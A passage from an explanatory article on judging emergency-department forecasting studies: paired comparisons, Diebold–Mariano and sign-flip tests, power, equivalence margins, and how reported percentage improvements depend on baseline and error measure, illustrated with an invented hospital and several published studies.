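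A confidence interval for an average shrinks as the number of weeks grows, however erratic the weeks are. Huang and colleagues interpret their narrow intervals as a sign of stable forecasting throughout the period, but the intervals can't show this. If the days were independent, the department's weekly MAEs would have a standard deviation of 8.4/√7 = 3.2, and about a third of weeks would fall outside the range of 6.4 to 12.8. Clustered errors would make the weekly MAEs vary more. The invented network's weekly MAEs are much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.90, yet its interval is four times as wide as SARIMA's in Florida because it comes from 12 weeks rather than about 400.

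The methods section describes a suitable measure of stability, the interquartile range of the weekly MAEs (the span of the middle half of the weeks). But the published figures seem to be based on daily errors. SARIMA's interquartile range is 9.48 and its median is 7.86, which is what daily errors with an average of 9.60 would give. Weekly averages would have an interquartile range of about 4 to 5 and a median much closer to 9.60. A roster planner who wants to know how bad a week can get would learn more from the MAE of the worst 5% of weeks, or from a separate MAE for each year. Both can be calculated from the study's own forecasts.

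## Testing whether one model beats another

The network's MAE over the 84 test days was 0.3 patients a day lower than SARIMA's. To judge whether it would also be lower in other weeks, the analysts have to study the difference between the two models' errors.

### Comparing errors on the same days

When two models forecast the same days, a virus wave or a snowstorm raises both models' errors, and subtracting one error from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. If the models are tested on different days, the difference in difficulty affects the comparison, so a neural network tested in a quiet spring could have lower errors than a SARIMA tested in a bad winter even if it is no better at forecasting.

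The analysts calculate the loss differential for each test week by subtracting the network's MAE from SARIMA's, so positive numbers mean that the network did better:

2.6, −1.4, 0.9, −2.2, 3.1, 0.2, −1.7, 1.5, −0.8, 2.4, −2.5, 1.5

The network won seven of the 12 weeks. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so the standard error is 1.98/√12 = 0.57, and the 95% confidence interval is

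0.3 ± 2.20 × 0.57, or −0.96 to 1.56

These weeks are therefore consistent with the network being anywhere from 1 patient a day worse than SARIMA in the long run to 1.6 better. If the hospital installs a single copy of the network, the interval widens to about −1.1 to 1.7 patients a day.

Overlap between two models' separate intervals is weak evidence that the models are equally good, though many readers check for it instead. SARIMA's interval over the 12 weeks is 10.4 to 11.8, which lies entirely inside the network's. Suppose each model's MAE has a standard error of 0.5. The separate 95% intervals then overlap until the MAEs are 1.96 apart. If the two models' errors were independent, a difference of 1.39 would already be significant at the 5% level, and if their weekly errors had a correlation of 0.9, a difference of 0.44 would be enough.

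If two intervals do not overlap, the difference between the models is significant, as long as both intervals measure test-period uncertainty. This is because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. The analysts' original interval of 10.6 to 11.0 came from training runs and does not measure test-period uncertainty, so it can't settle the comparison with SARIMA.

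Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Statistical, Machine Learning, and Exploratory Deep Learning Models*, calculated both kinds of interval. They forecast monthly averages of three eye measurements at a Beijing hospital, two of how long the tear film stays intact after a blink and one of tear volume. The series is as short as many hospital series, with 65 months of data and eight test windows of three months each. For each window, they divided each measurement's RMSE by that measurement's standard deviation in the training data and averaged the three results.

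A straight trend line had the lowest average error of nine models, 0.875, with an interval of 0.497 to 1.421. Simple exponential smoothing followed at 0.907, with an interval of 0.528 to 1.372. The interval for the paired difference was −0.217 to 0.135, less than half as wide as either model's own interval. An interval that narrow implies that the two models' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.9 across windows. Pairing helps less in the invented example, where the correlation is 0.2.

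Even the narrower interval includes zero and is wide in practical terms, since the trend line could be anywhere from 24% better to 15% worse than exponential smoothing. The trend line had the lowest error in only one of the eight windows, while SARIMA, which ranked third on average, had the lowest in three.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The standard test for loss differentials comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). It works with almost any measure of loss, including one that penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. The errors need not follow a normal distribution, and they can be correlated over time and between the two models. With *L* for the chosen loss, such as the absolute or squared error, the loss differential at time *t* is

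d(t) = L(SARIMA's error at t) − L(network's error at t)

If *d̄* is the average of the *n* differentials, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n)

where ω² is the long-run variance of the differentials, which allows for the correlation between neighbouring values. With γ₀ for the variance of the differentials and γⱼ for the covariance between values *j* steps apart, the original estimate for forecasts *h* steps ahead is

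ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

The sum stops at *h* − 1 because two ideal forecasts made *h* or more steps apart share no source of error. In large samples, a statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

That threshold is too lenient for short tests, because ω² is itself a rough estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that shrinks the statistic:

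corrected DM = DM × √( (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n )

They also replaced 1.96 with the larger threshold from the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The correction multiplies the statistic by 0.92 for 84 daily values and a seven-day horizon, and by 0.75 for 30 daily values and an eight-day horizon.

The invented hospital makes one set of seven forecasts each Sunday, and the sets do not overlap, so the analysts can apply the test to the 12 weekly averages with *h* = 1. The uncorrected statistic is 0.55 and the corrected one is 0.53. With *h* = 1, the corrected test is identical to an ordinary paired *t*-test on the weekly differences. Its p-value is 0.61, which is little evidence of a difference.

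The original formula can give a negative variance on short tests, which is impossible. If the hospital forecast two weeks ahead instead of one, *h* would be 2 and the formula would add 2γ₁ to γ₀. For the 12 differences above, γ₀ is 3.58 and γ₁ is −2.40, so the estimated variance is 3.58 − 4.80, or about −1.2. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero. The statistic would then be infinite, and the analysts would conclude that the network is better even though the difference is well within chance.

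In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, got negative variance estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. Other estimators prevent this by giving less weight to covariances at longer lags. With one such set of weights (γ₁ counted at half strength), the variance estimate in the invented example is 1.18 and the statistic is 0.95, still far from significant.

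Newer versions of the test include more covariances and raise the threshold to allow for the extra noise. For 84 daily values, a common rule uses a window of 12 days and a threshold of 2.39 instead of 1.96. In *ForeComp*, a free R package, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated several versions with 75 forecasts from two equally accurate methods whose loss differentials were correlated well beyond the horizon. The table gives the share of tests that wrongly found a difference, which should be 5%.

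| Version of the test | One step ahead | Three steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With the 1997 correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Larger window, higher threshold | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| *t*-test on the averages of ten blocks | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.2% |

The 1997 correction works well enough at short horizons, but at 12 steps it produces twice as many false wins as it should. The *t*-test on block averages does nearly as well as the more elaborate method and is much easier to explain to a hospital manager. The analysts' weekly calculation is this same test, using 12 one-week blocks.

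The choice of Diebold–Mariano test version can change the conclusion. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a forecast of no change over 40 quarters. The difference was significant under the original test, which gave a statistic of 2.79, and under two other standard versions. It was not significant under four versions designed for short samples, which Shin and Schor recommend relying on. Readers cannot judge a p-value near 0.05 in a hospital paper that names only "the Diebold–Mariano test".

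### What the test assumes, and what it compares

The main assumptions, set out in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), are that the loss differential (the difference between the two models' losses) is stationary, that its values far apart in time are nearly unrelated, and that its average is approximately normal in long samples. Arrivals can have trends and seasonal patterns as long as the loss differential does not.

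Hospital data can break these assumptions even when both models are sensible. If the network beats SARIMA only during influenza waves, its average advantage depends on how many winter weeks the test contains. A pandemic can reverse the ranking for months. Plotting the weekly differences in date order shows whether the advantage is spread across the test period or concentrated in a few weeks.

A significant result also applies only to the two sets of forecasts compared. Diebold (2015) wrote that he and Mariano had designed the test to compare forecasts, and he objected to its widespread use for comparing models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) commented that the test would have had little success if it had suited only judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because such data are scarce. Most hospital studies use it on forecasts from models. This can support the conclusion that "these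 forecasts were more accurate in this period", but not that "neural networks are better than SARIMA", since other settings or another three years of training data could reverse the result.

The distinction also affects what "equally accurate" means. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, explain that the original framework compares models as if researchers knew their true parameters. Under that assumption, adding temperature to a SARIMA model can never make its forecasts worse, even if temperature hardly matters. In practice, a hospital must estimate the effect of temperature from three years of data, and a poor estimate can make the forecasts worse.

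*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) presents a test that keeps the error from estimating a model's parameters in the comparison. The test therefore compares whole forecasting methods, including the amount of training data, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. A sliding training window of fixed length suits this test because the estimation error then stays about the same throughout the test period.

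### An exact test for a handful of windows

The exact sign-flip test doesn't need an estimate of the variance, which is unreliable with only six or eight test windows. If nothing favours either model, a window in which SARIMA's error is 2.6 higher was just as likely to have come out 2.6 lower. The analysts can therefore calculate the average difference for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the window differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

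Li and colleagues used this test on their eight windows, which have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Their p-value for the trend line against exponential smoothing was 0.789, which corresponds to 202 of the 256. The 12 invented weeks have 4,096 possible combinations and give a p-value of about 0.6, consistent with the *t*-test.

The number of windows limits how small the p-value can be. Even if one model wins every window, two of the possible sign combinations, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/16 = 0.125 with four windows and 2/32 = 0.063 with five. A study needs at least six windows for the test to give a significant result at the 5% level.

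The test does not require normally distributed differences, but it assumes that the windows are independent and that, if the models are equally accurate, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely. Two of the Beijing windows, July to September and August to October 2023, shared two months. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, leaving out one of these windows each time, and again found no clear winner. Overlapping windows matter more when a result is barely significant, because they inflate the number of combinations and so the apparent evidence.

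### How many weeks it takes to detect a gain

The power of a test is its chance of finding a difference that really exists. For a paired test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of weeks needed is approximately

weeks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (true gain)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weekly differences. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the network's true gain were 0.3 patients a day and *s* were 1.98, the hospital would need about 340 weeks, or six and a half years. The table gives the smallest true gain that tests of different lengths would detect 80% of the time, assuming independent weeks.

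| Weeks in the test | True gain, patients a day | As a share of SARIMA's MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.76 | 16% |
| 26 | 1.13 | 10% |
| 52 | 0.78 | 7% |
| 104 | 0.55 | 5% |
| 340 | 0.30 | 2.7% |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many weeks of forecasts. The Florida study has about 400 weeks, enough to detect small differences, but few hospital tests are nearly that long.

Fewer weeks are also needed when the two models' errors rise and fall together. If the network's and SARIMA's weekly errors had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the standard deviation of the differences would fall to 1.06, and about 97 weeks would be enough. A hospital can raise the correlation by giving both models the same holiday inputs and refitting schedule, so that avoidable differences do not add noise.

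Having more forecasts to compare helps much more than choosing a better version of the test. In a simulation where one of two methods was better, Shin and Schor adjusted every version to have the same rate of false positives. With 75 one-step forecasts, the versions detected the difference 9% to 13% of the time. With 1,000, most detected it more than 70% of the time.

### Why significant gains from short tests are too large

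If the network's true gain is 0.3, a 12-week test has only about an 8% chance of a significant result, slightly above the 5% for two equal models. With a standard error of 0.57, the average difference has to exceed 1.26 to be significant, so any significant estimate of the gain would be at least four times the true value. The reported improvement over SARIMA would then be 11% or more, when the real one is 2.7%. About one significant result in ten would favour the wrong model.

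Significant gains from short tests tend to be exaggerated because a short test usually reaches significance only when chance has inflated the gain. Suppose 100 hospitals each run the same 12-week comparison and only those with significant results publish. About eight papers would appear, most reporting large gains from a neural network, and each calculation would be correct. A later, longer test at any of those hospitals would probably find a much smaller gain. Readers should therefore be more sceptical of a large significant gain from a short test than of a small one from a long test.

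### Thirty days in Craiova

Sas and colleagues compared SARIMA with Prophet on 30 of their 485 days of data from Craiova, Romania. SARIMA had an RMSE of 22.59 patients, 4% lower than Prophet's 23.54. They ran a Diebold–Mariano test, got a p-value of 0.575, and did not claim that SARIMA was better.

Prophet had the lower RMSE in three of the four test windows. SARIMA's overall lead came from the eight days around Easter, when its RMSE was 30.2 and Prophet's was 35.3. On the other 22 days, Prophet's RMSE was about 17.4 and SARIMA's about 19.1, which makes Prophet's 9% lower. Both models had information about Romanian holidays, so the Easter result may show how well each handles a long religious holiday, but one Easter is not enough to tell.

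The test used squared errors. The average loss differential was −44.2, with a standard error of 77.9 and a 95% interval from about −204 to 115. If Prophet's RMSE is held at 23.54, that interval corresponds to SARIMA being anywhere from 20% better to 10% worse. In their main test, Sas and colleagues allowed for correlation only between neighbouring days, although their forecasts reached up to eight days ahead. They repeated the test with other settings and reached the same conclusion.

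They deny that the result reflects low power. They argue that the Diebold–Mariano test finds too many differences in samples this small, so its failure to find one here makes their conclusion conservative. They are right that a small-sample correction would raise the p-value further, but a test that produces too many false positives can still miss real differences. With a standard error of 77.9, the true differential would have to be about 218 for an 80% chance of a significant result. SARIMA's RMSE would then be about 18.3, 22% lower than Prophet's. The test would usually have missed a real advantage of 5% or 10%.

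### No significant difference is not equality

Sas and colleagues hypothesized that the two models would not differ significantly, and counted the p-value of 0.575 as support. A worse test makes such a hypothesis easier to support. With four days of data instead of 30, almost any two models would show no significant difference. Li and colleagues instead decided to treat a non-significant comparison as no clear evidence that either model was better, and stated that it did not show equivalence.

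To show that two models are practically equal, researchers need a margin of equivalence, the largest difference that would not matter to the hospital. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can declare the models equivalent at the 5% level. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of that range.

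The margin should come from the decision, not from the data. Suppose the invented hospital's managers estimate that each patient of average error costs $40 a day in overtime and idle staff, and that maintaining the network would cost $7,300 a year more than maintaining SARIMA. The network pays for itself if it reduces the MAE by at least

7,300 / (365 × 40) = 0.5 patients a day

A margin of 0.5 is therefore defensible. The $40 is a rough estimate, so the managers should also check the margins for $20 and $80, which are 1.0 and 0.25. Without a cost estimate, they could ask how large a change in the forecast would alter a roster. Li and colleagues note that nobody has established how accurate forecasts of their eye measurements need to be, so a margin for those forecasts would be hard to justify.

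For the 12 weeks of invented data, the 90% interval is −0.72 to 1.32. It extends below −0.5 and above 0.5, so the analysts can't claim that the network is better, worse or equivalent. If the models were equally accurate, the hospital would need about 134 weeks of data for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 0.5.

The analysts must fix the equivalence margin before they see the test errors. If they chose 1.5 patients a day afterwards, the interval would fit inside the margin and they could report that the models were equivalent, even though a difference of that size is 14% of SARIMA's MAE and would be worth about $22,000 a year on the managers' figures.

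For the cost argument, the managers need to know only whether the network's gain over SARIMA could exceed 0.5. The upper end of the interval is 1.32, so it could. They do not need to know whether SARIMA might be much better, because in that case they would keep it anyway.

### Choosing without waiting for significance

A hospital has to use some forecast next week and can't wait six and a half years to choose a model. Significance tests guard against reporting a difference that doesn't exist, which is a sensible priority for a paper that will influence other hospitals. A manager faces different risks, because choosing the wrong model does little harm if the two are nearly equal.

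The manager can therefore decide by comparing expected costs, rather than by using the p-value of 0.61. The best estimate of the network's gain is 0.3 patients a day, worth about $4,400 a year. That is less than the $7,300 in extra maintenance, so the hospital should keep SARIMA. If the network cost no more to run, the estimate would slightly favour it, although the estimate is probably too high if the analysts tried several networks first.

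Sas and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and suggest choosing on ease of use. SARIMA gives an explicit estimate of the holiday effect, about 19 extra patients, while Prophet takes less effort to set up and copes better with missing days. This is good advice even though their test did not show that the models are equally accurate. It would be less persuasive if one model had needed far fewer resources to run and the other had possibly been 20% better.

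Some forecasters apply a stricter rule and adopt the more complex model only if it is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst tested this rule on simulated series of 100 and 200 values. They used two models to forecast most of the second half of each series, then chose one to forecast the final value. They either picked the model with the lower error so far or chose the more complex model only if it also passed a Diebold–Mariano test.

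In one of Costantini and Kunst's designs, based on US output growth with 100 values, adding a significance test cut the number of times they chose the complex model from 303 to 58 in 1,000 series. The average squared error of the final forecasts hardly changed. The stricter rule gave the better forecast in 123 series and the worse one in 122. In another design, where both models were simpler than the process that generated the data, the stricter rule clearly helped with 100 values and helped less with 200. They conclude that adding a significance test does not systematically improve accuracy.

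The models tested were small and linear, so the results may not carry over to neural networks, whose errors can be much larger when training goes wrong. But the results suggest that a hospital that chooses the simpler model whenever a test is inconclusive will neither lose nor gain much accuracy.

The invented hospital can also keep collecting evidence after it chooses a model. Staff could use SARIMA while running the network in the background and saving both forecasts every Sunday. After another year, the analysts would have 64 weeks of paired errors covering every season. If the weekly differences varied as much as before, the interval would extend about 0.5 to either side of the average instead of 1.26.

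## Reporting improvement as a percentage

The hypothetical hospital's analysts wrote that their network was 20% better than the baseline. They could also have correctly calculated the improvement as 2.7%, 25% or about 36% from the same 84 days of forecasts. The percentage depends on the choice of baseline, error measure and denominator.

### Relative improvement and the skill score

Relative improvement is the reduction in error divided by the baseline's error:

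relative improvement = (baseline's error − model's error) / baseline's error = 1 − model's error / baseline's error

The network's MAE was 10.8, so its improvement is (13.5 − 10.8)/13.5 = 20% over the seasonal naive forecast and (11.1 − 10.8)/11.1 = 2.7% over SARIMA. SARIMA is itself 18% better than the seasonal naive forecast, so a hospital could get most of that 20% improvement without a neural network.

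Weather forecasters call the same quantity a skill score. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, define it using the two methods' long-run average errors, so a figure calculated from a test period is only an estimate. A skill score of zero means the two methods are equally accurate, and a negative score means the new method is worse.

A perfect forecast would have a skill score of 100%, which no hospital can reach. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* makes this objection about forecasts of probabilities, and it applies equally to patient counts. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 150 a day, a forecaster who knew each day's true average would still have an MAE of about 9.8. The largest possible improvement would then be 12% over SARIMA and 28% over the seasonal naive forecast. A gain of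 2.7% looks less trivial when the limit is 12%, but it is no more certain.

### How the percentage grows while the model stays the same

The easiest way to get a large percentage improvement is to choose a weak baseline. The table shows the improvements that two hospital studies could have reported with different baselines. The first three rows compare the MAE of XGBoost in Huang and colleagues' Florida study with that of other models in the study. The last four compare the RMSE of the hybrid model in Tabesh and colleagues' Mashhad study with that of other models there.

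| Model | Baseline | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Florida | SARIMA | 0% |
| XGBoost, Florida | ARIMA | 9% |
| XGBoost, Florida | LSTM | 20% |
| Hybrid, Mashhad | Calendar and weather regression | 3% |
| Hybrid, Mashhad | ARIMAX | 10% |
| Hybrid, Mashhad | Neural network | 24% |
| Hybrid, Mashhad | LSTM | 39% |

A well-known model can be a weak baseline if it lacks useful inputs or tuning. In *Forecasting Surgical Bed Utilization*, SARIMA forecasts made more than two weeks ahead had an RMSE of 43.08 without holiday information and 24.38 with it, a 43% reduction. A new model compared only with the version without holiday information could show an improvement of about 40% and still be less accurate than the version with it. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take planned interventions into account, found that minimal tuning raised the skill scores of its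 simple regression baselines by 7 to 9 percentage points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the tuned versions on the test data.

Dividing by the new model's error instead of the baseline's also makes the percentage larger. The network's MAE is 20% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, but the same gap becomes 25% when divided by the network's MAE. Tuominen and colleagues report in their preprint that the seasonal naive forecast was 22% worse than ARIMA, which means ARIMA was 18% better.

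Percentage improvements are larger when they are calculated from squared errors. If a model lowers the RMSE by 10%, its mean squared error is 0.9² = 0.81 times the baseline's, a reduction of 19%. Small percentages roughly double. For seasonal data, the R function *skill_score* uses a seasonal naive forecast as the baseline, and the example in its documentation uses the mean squared error. For the invented network, using that baseline with the mean squared error would turn 20% into about 36%, assuming that the RMSE differs between the models by the same proportion as the MAE.

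A paper may report squared errors without saying so. The Finnish preprint lists an RMSE of 87 patients for N-BEATS and 111 for ARIMA, which would be a 22% improvement. But the department never held more than 124 patients and N-BEATS had an MAE of about 7, so an RMSE of 87 is impossible. The RMSE column almost certainly contains mean squared errors. Their square roots are 9.3 and 10.5, an improvement of 11%, which is also the improvement the preprint reports for MAE.

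A reported improvement is also ambiguous when the error is itself a percentage. A fall in MAPE from 10% to 8% is a drop of 2 percentage points, or 20%, so one paper might report it as "improved by 2%" and another as "improved by 20%". In the Taiwanese study, the pretrained model's error of 7.59% was about half a percentage point, or 6%, below LightGBM's 8.08%. Skill scores have the same problem. If a skill score rises from 20% to 28%, it gains 8 percentage points, but the error falls from 80% to 72% of the baseline's, a 10% reduction.

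The phrase "up to" lets a paper report only the best of many results. In the fifth week of the invented test, the network's error was 23% lower than SARIMA's, and in the eleventh it was 24% higher. A paper could therefore truthfully say the network was "up to 23% better than SARIMA", even though it may be no better overall. Papers more often pick out the best forecast horizon or hospital than the best week.

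### Averaging percentages

Averaging percentage improvements across wards can show a gain even when the total error is unchanged. Suppose that on a small ward SARIMA has an MAE of 1.0 patients a day and the network 0.6, and that on a large ward SARIMA has 10.0 and the network 10.4. The network is 40% better on the small ward and 4% worse on the large one, an average improvement of 18%, but the two wards' MAEs add up to 11.0 patients a day for both models.

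Averaged percentages also depend on which model is the baseline. If the network's error is half of SARIMA's on one ward and double on another, its improvements are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. With the network as the baseline, SARIMA's improvements also average −25%, so each model appears to be 25% worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object to arithmetic averaging because it is biased toward the benchmark and because a few series with tiny benchmark errors can dominate the result.

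Their remedy is the geometric mean of the error ratios. With *r* for the model's error divided by the baseline's on each of *k* wards,

average ratio = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k), and improvement = 1 − average ratio

Ratios of 1/2 and 2 multiply to 1, so the two models are rated equal whichever is the baseline. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to summarize results on 100 forecasting tasks, limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to keep one failed forecast from dominating the average. The ratios can use any error measure, but percentages being compared should use the same one. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) applies the formula to mean squared errors, which makes its percentages roughly twice as large as they would be with the RMSE.

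The geometric mean does not correct for ward size. In the first example it gives √(0.6 × 1.04) = 0.79, an improvement of 21%, because the small ward counts as much as the large one. The version in Hewamalage and colleagues weights each series by its number of forecasts, so two wards with daily forecasts still get equal weight. A hospital that cares about total staffing should therefore add up the errors across wards before calculating the percentage. The geometric mean is better for judging how well a method does on a typical ward.

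### An interval for the percentage

The analysts can calculate an interval for the 2.7% with the block bootstrap. They draw 12 weeks as before, but average each model's errors separately over those weeks and then divide the network's average by SARIMA's. In the draw described earlier, the network's MAE is 11.55 and SARIMA's is 11.20, so the network is 3.1% worse.

Over 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results run from about −7% to 12%. Having only 12 blocks calls for more extreme percentiles, which widen the range to about −9% to 14%. A 14% improvement is probably unachievable, because it would put the MAE at 9.5 when even a forecaster who knew every day's true average would be expected to have an MAE of 9.8.

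Drawing different weeks for the two models would lose the benefit of pairing. This would make little difference in the invented example, because the weekly errors have a correlation of only 0.2. If the two models' errors varied by similar amounts and had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would be about three times as wide as it should be.

When the gain is small, a shortcut is to divide the ends of the paired interval in patients by the baseline's MAE. Dividing −0.96 and 1.56 by SARIMA's MAE of 11.1 also gives −9% to 14%. This treats the baseline's error as exact, which matters more for an improvement of 20% or 40%, so resampling the ratio is safer for gains that large.

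Pohle and colleagues recommend the same approach with overlapping blocks. For a test of *N* time points, they suggest a block length of about three times the fourth root of *N*, which is nine days for an 84-day test, and checking the result with other lengths. One of their examples shows why the interval is worth reporting. They compared two economic forecasting models over 116 quarters. The model whose parameters could change over time had a 1.8% lower mean squared error, with a 90% interval from 14.4% worse to 18% better. A significance test would have shown only that the difference was not significant.

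Analysts who report several horizons or hospitals need wider intervals if they intend to pick out the best result. With seven horizons, they can replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.69, which makes each interval 37% wider and keeps the chance that at least one misses its true value at 5% or less. In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, intervals calculated one at a time did poorly at containing all the true values at once, even when there were only a few.

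### Six methods in San Diego

The San Diego study by Poursoltan and colleagues illustrates most of these choices. It tested six methods of forecasting the number of boarding patients at two emergency departments over 123 days, from 1 July to 31 October 2024, after training on data from October 2022 onwards. The median number of boarding patients was 45.5 at La Jolla and 12 at Hillcrest. The baseline was the average of the past two weeks, which was the default in the hospitals' records software.

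The other methods were the vector autoregression (VAR), XGBoost, TimesFM, TimesFM with outside variables, and a hybrid. In the hybrid, the VAR forecasts inputs such as the number of planned operations and the number of patients in the hospital, and XGBoost then uses those forecasts to predict the boarding count. The table gives each method's RMSE, in patients, for forecasts one to four days ahead.

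| Method | La Jolla, 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | Hillcrest, 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week average | 14.85 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| VAR | 8.76 | 10.96 | 12.12 | 12.62 | 5.09 | 5.04 | 5.87 | 5.91 |
| XGBoost | 10.18 | 13.12 | 13.66 | 12.50 | 5.28 | 6.02 | 6.89 | 7.31 |
| Hybrid | 8.55 | 10.62 | 12.07 | 12.52 | 5.08 | 5.74 | 5.85 | 5.90 |
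| TimesFM | 14.54 | 14.79 | 15.36 | 16.88 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.87 | 6.00 |
| TimesFM with outside variables | 8.66 | 11.37 | 12.48 | 13.37 | 5.05 | 5.76 | 6.14 | 6.38 |

One day ahead at La Jolla, the hybrid's RMSE was 42% lower than the two-week average's and 2.4% lower than the VAR's. The 42% matters for deciding whether to replace the hospital's old method, and the 2.4% for deciding whether to add XGBoost to the VAR. The VAR reduced the RMSE by 6.1 patients, and adding XGBoost reduced it by another 0.2. The health system put the VAR into live use, partly because staff could interpret it, and these numbers support that choice.

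The gain over the two-week average is large partly because that average ignores the day of the week. La Jolla receives many patients from clinics and performs more surgery, so its boarding numbers differ between weekdays and weekends. At Hillcrest, where most patients come on their own, the hybrid's gains were only 5% to 19%. The study did not include a seasonal naive forecast or SARIMA, so it is unknown how much of the 42% came from the weekly pattern.

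The baseline's errors are also identical at all four horizons, which is odd. The paper explains that the baseline's forecast does not change with the horizon, but the same forecast for Tuesday and for Friday is compared with different counts, so the errors should differ. The percentages at some horizons are therefore probably slightly wrong.

The abstract gives the hybrid's gains over the VAR as 0 to 3%. This matches seven of the eight comparisons in the table, but two days ahead at Hillcrest the hybrid's RMSE is 5.74 and the VAR's is 5.04, so the hybrid is 14% worse. The table's bold type and the paper's count of wins agree with the printed 5.04, but it is quite possibly a misprint, because it would make the VAR more accurate two days ahead than one, while every other fitted or pretrained method became less accurate. A value of 5.84 would differ by only one digit and give the hybrid a gain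 of 1.7%. By geometric mean, the hybrid is 0.7% worse than the VAR over all eight comparisons as printed, and 1.1% better if the doubtful one is left out.

Poursoltan and colleagues describe the VAR-based models' errors as "significantly lower" than the baseline's, but they report no confidence interval or test for any difference between methods. The RMSEs alone allow a rough calculation, assuming independent days and normally distributed errors. Even if the hybrid's errors were unrelated to those of the two-week average, the 95% interval for the 42% improvement would be about 31% to 52%. Correlation between days would widen the interval, but the gain at La Jolla is almost certainly real. For the 2.4% improvement to be significant, the daily errors of the hybrid and the VAR would need a correlation of about 0.99, which is very high for forecasts from two different kinds of model.

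The test also provides little evidence about current pretrained models. The *TabPFN-3.5* technical report (2026) compared 29 methods on fev-bench and ranked five above TabPFN-3.5, including TimesFM-3, a later version of the model used in San Diego.

### The 41% and other studies' 10 to 30%

Poursoltan and colleagues write in their discussion that their 41% reduction in RMSE exceeds the 10 to 30% typically reported for forecasts of arrivals. The 41% is the best of the VAR's eight results, for forecasts one day ahead at La Jolla. At the other horizons and at Hillcrest, the VAR's gains over the two-week average ranged from 5% to 26%. The geometric mean of all eight is 19%, in the middle of the 10 to 30% range.

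The paper cites two studies for the 10 to 30% improvement. One is the published version of the Finnish study, which forecast the number of patients in the department each hour, not arrivals, and measured its gains in MAE against ARIMA. In the preprint, N-BEATS was 11% better than ARIMA but 27% better than the seasonal naive forecast, so using the weaker baseline would have put the same model near the top of the range. The other study, *Predicting daily emergency department visits using machine learning could increase accuracy* (Gafni-Pappas and Khan, 2023), forecast daily visits to a hospital in Michigan and found that a random forest was only slightly better than simple exponential smoothing. Its abstract gives no percentage.

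The possible gain over a two-week average depends on the target. Many of today's boarding patients will still be there tomorrow, and planned surgery is known in advance, so a good model of boarding can use a lot of information that the average misses. Arrivals are much more random. A 41% gain on boarding and an 11% gain on arrivals could therefore come from equally good models, and the difference is not evidence that one research team forecasts better than the other.

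### What a gain means for staff and beds

Percentages are still the best way to compare results between hospitals of different sizes. For forecasts one day ahead, the VAR's RMSE was 6.1 patients lower than the two-week average's at La Jolla and 1.2 lower at Hillcrest, mostly because La Jolla had more boarding patients. The percentage reductions, 41% and 18%, are easier to compare, provided both sites use the same baseline, error measure and horizon.

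A manager also needs the gain in units that affect a decision. The network's 2.7% improvement over SARIMA is 0.3 patients a day. The managers estimated that this was worth about $4,400 a year, less than the extra cost of maintaining the network. A small percentage can also be a large number of beds. Fattouh and colleagues report errors of 3.2% to 3.5% for bed occupancy in Freiburg, but with about 1,230 beds occupied, that is 39 to 43 beds, more than a ward.

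The number of days on which a forecast is close enough is often clearer than either figure. Huang and colleagues counted how often each model came within 5, 10, 15 and 20 patients of the true number, as margins a department might absorb. XGBoost had a 20% lower MAE than the LSTM and came within 20 patients on about 90% of days, compared with 83%, a difference of roughly 26 days a year. If errors are normally distributed, the invented network would come within 20 patients on about four more days a year than SARIMA and about 36 more than the seasonal naive forecast.

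The usefulness of a gain in accuracy also depends on how far ahead staff must make decisions. Hu (2024), in *Use of Real-Time Information to Predict Future Arrivals in the Emergency Department*, found that adding information such as holidays, weather and Google searches made forecasts 5 to 11% more accurate at one academic hospital. Today's searches could help a manager decide whether to call in an extra nurse this evening, but they are unlikely to help with a roster fixed six weeks ahead. A percentage improvement in forecasts made a few hours ahead should therefore not be used to justify changes to that roster.

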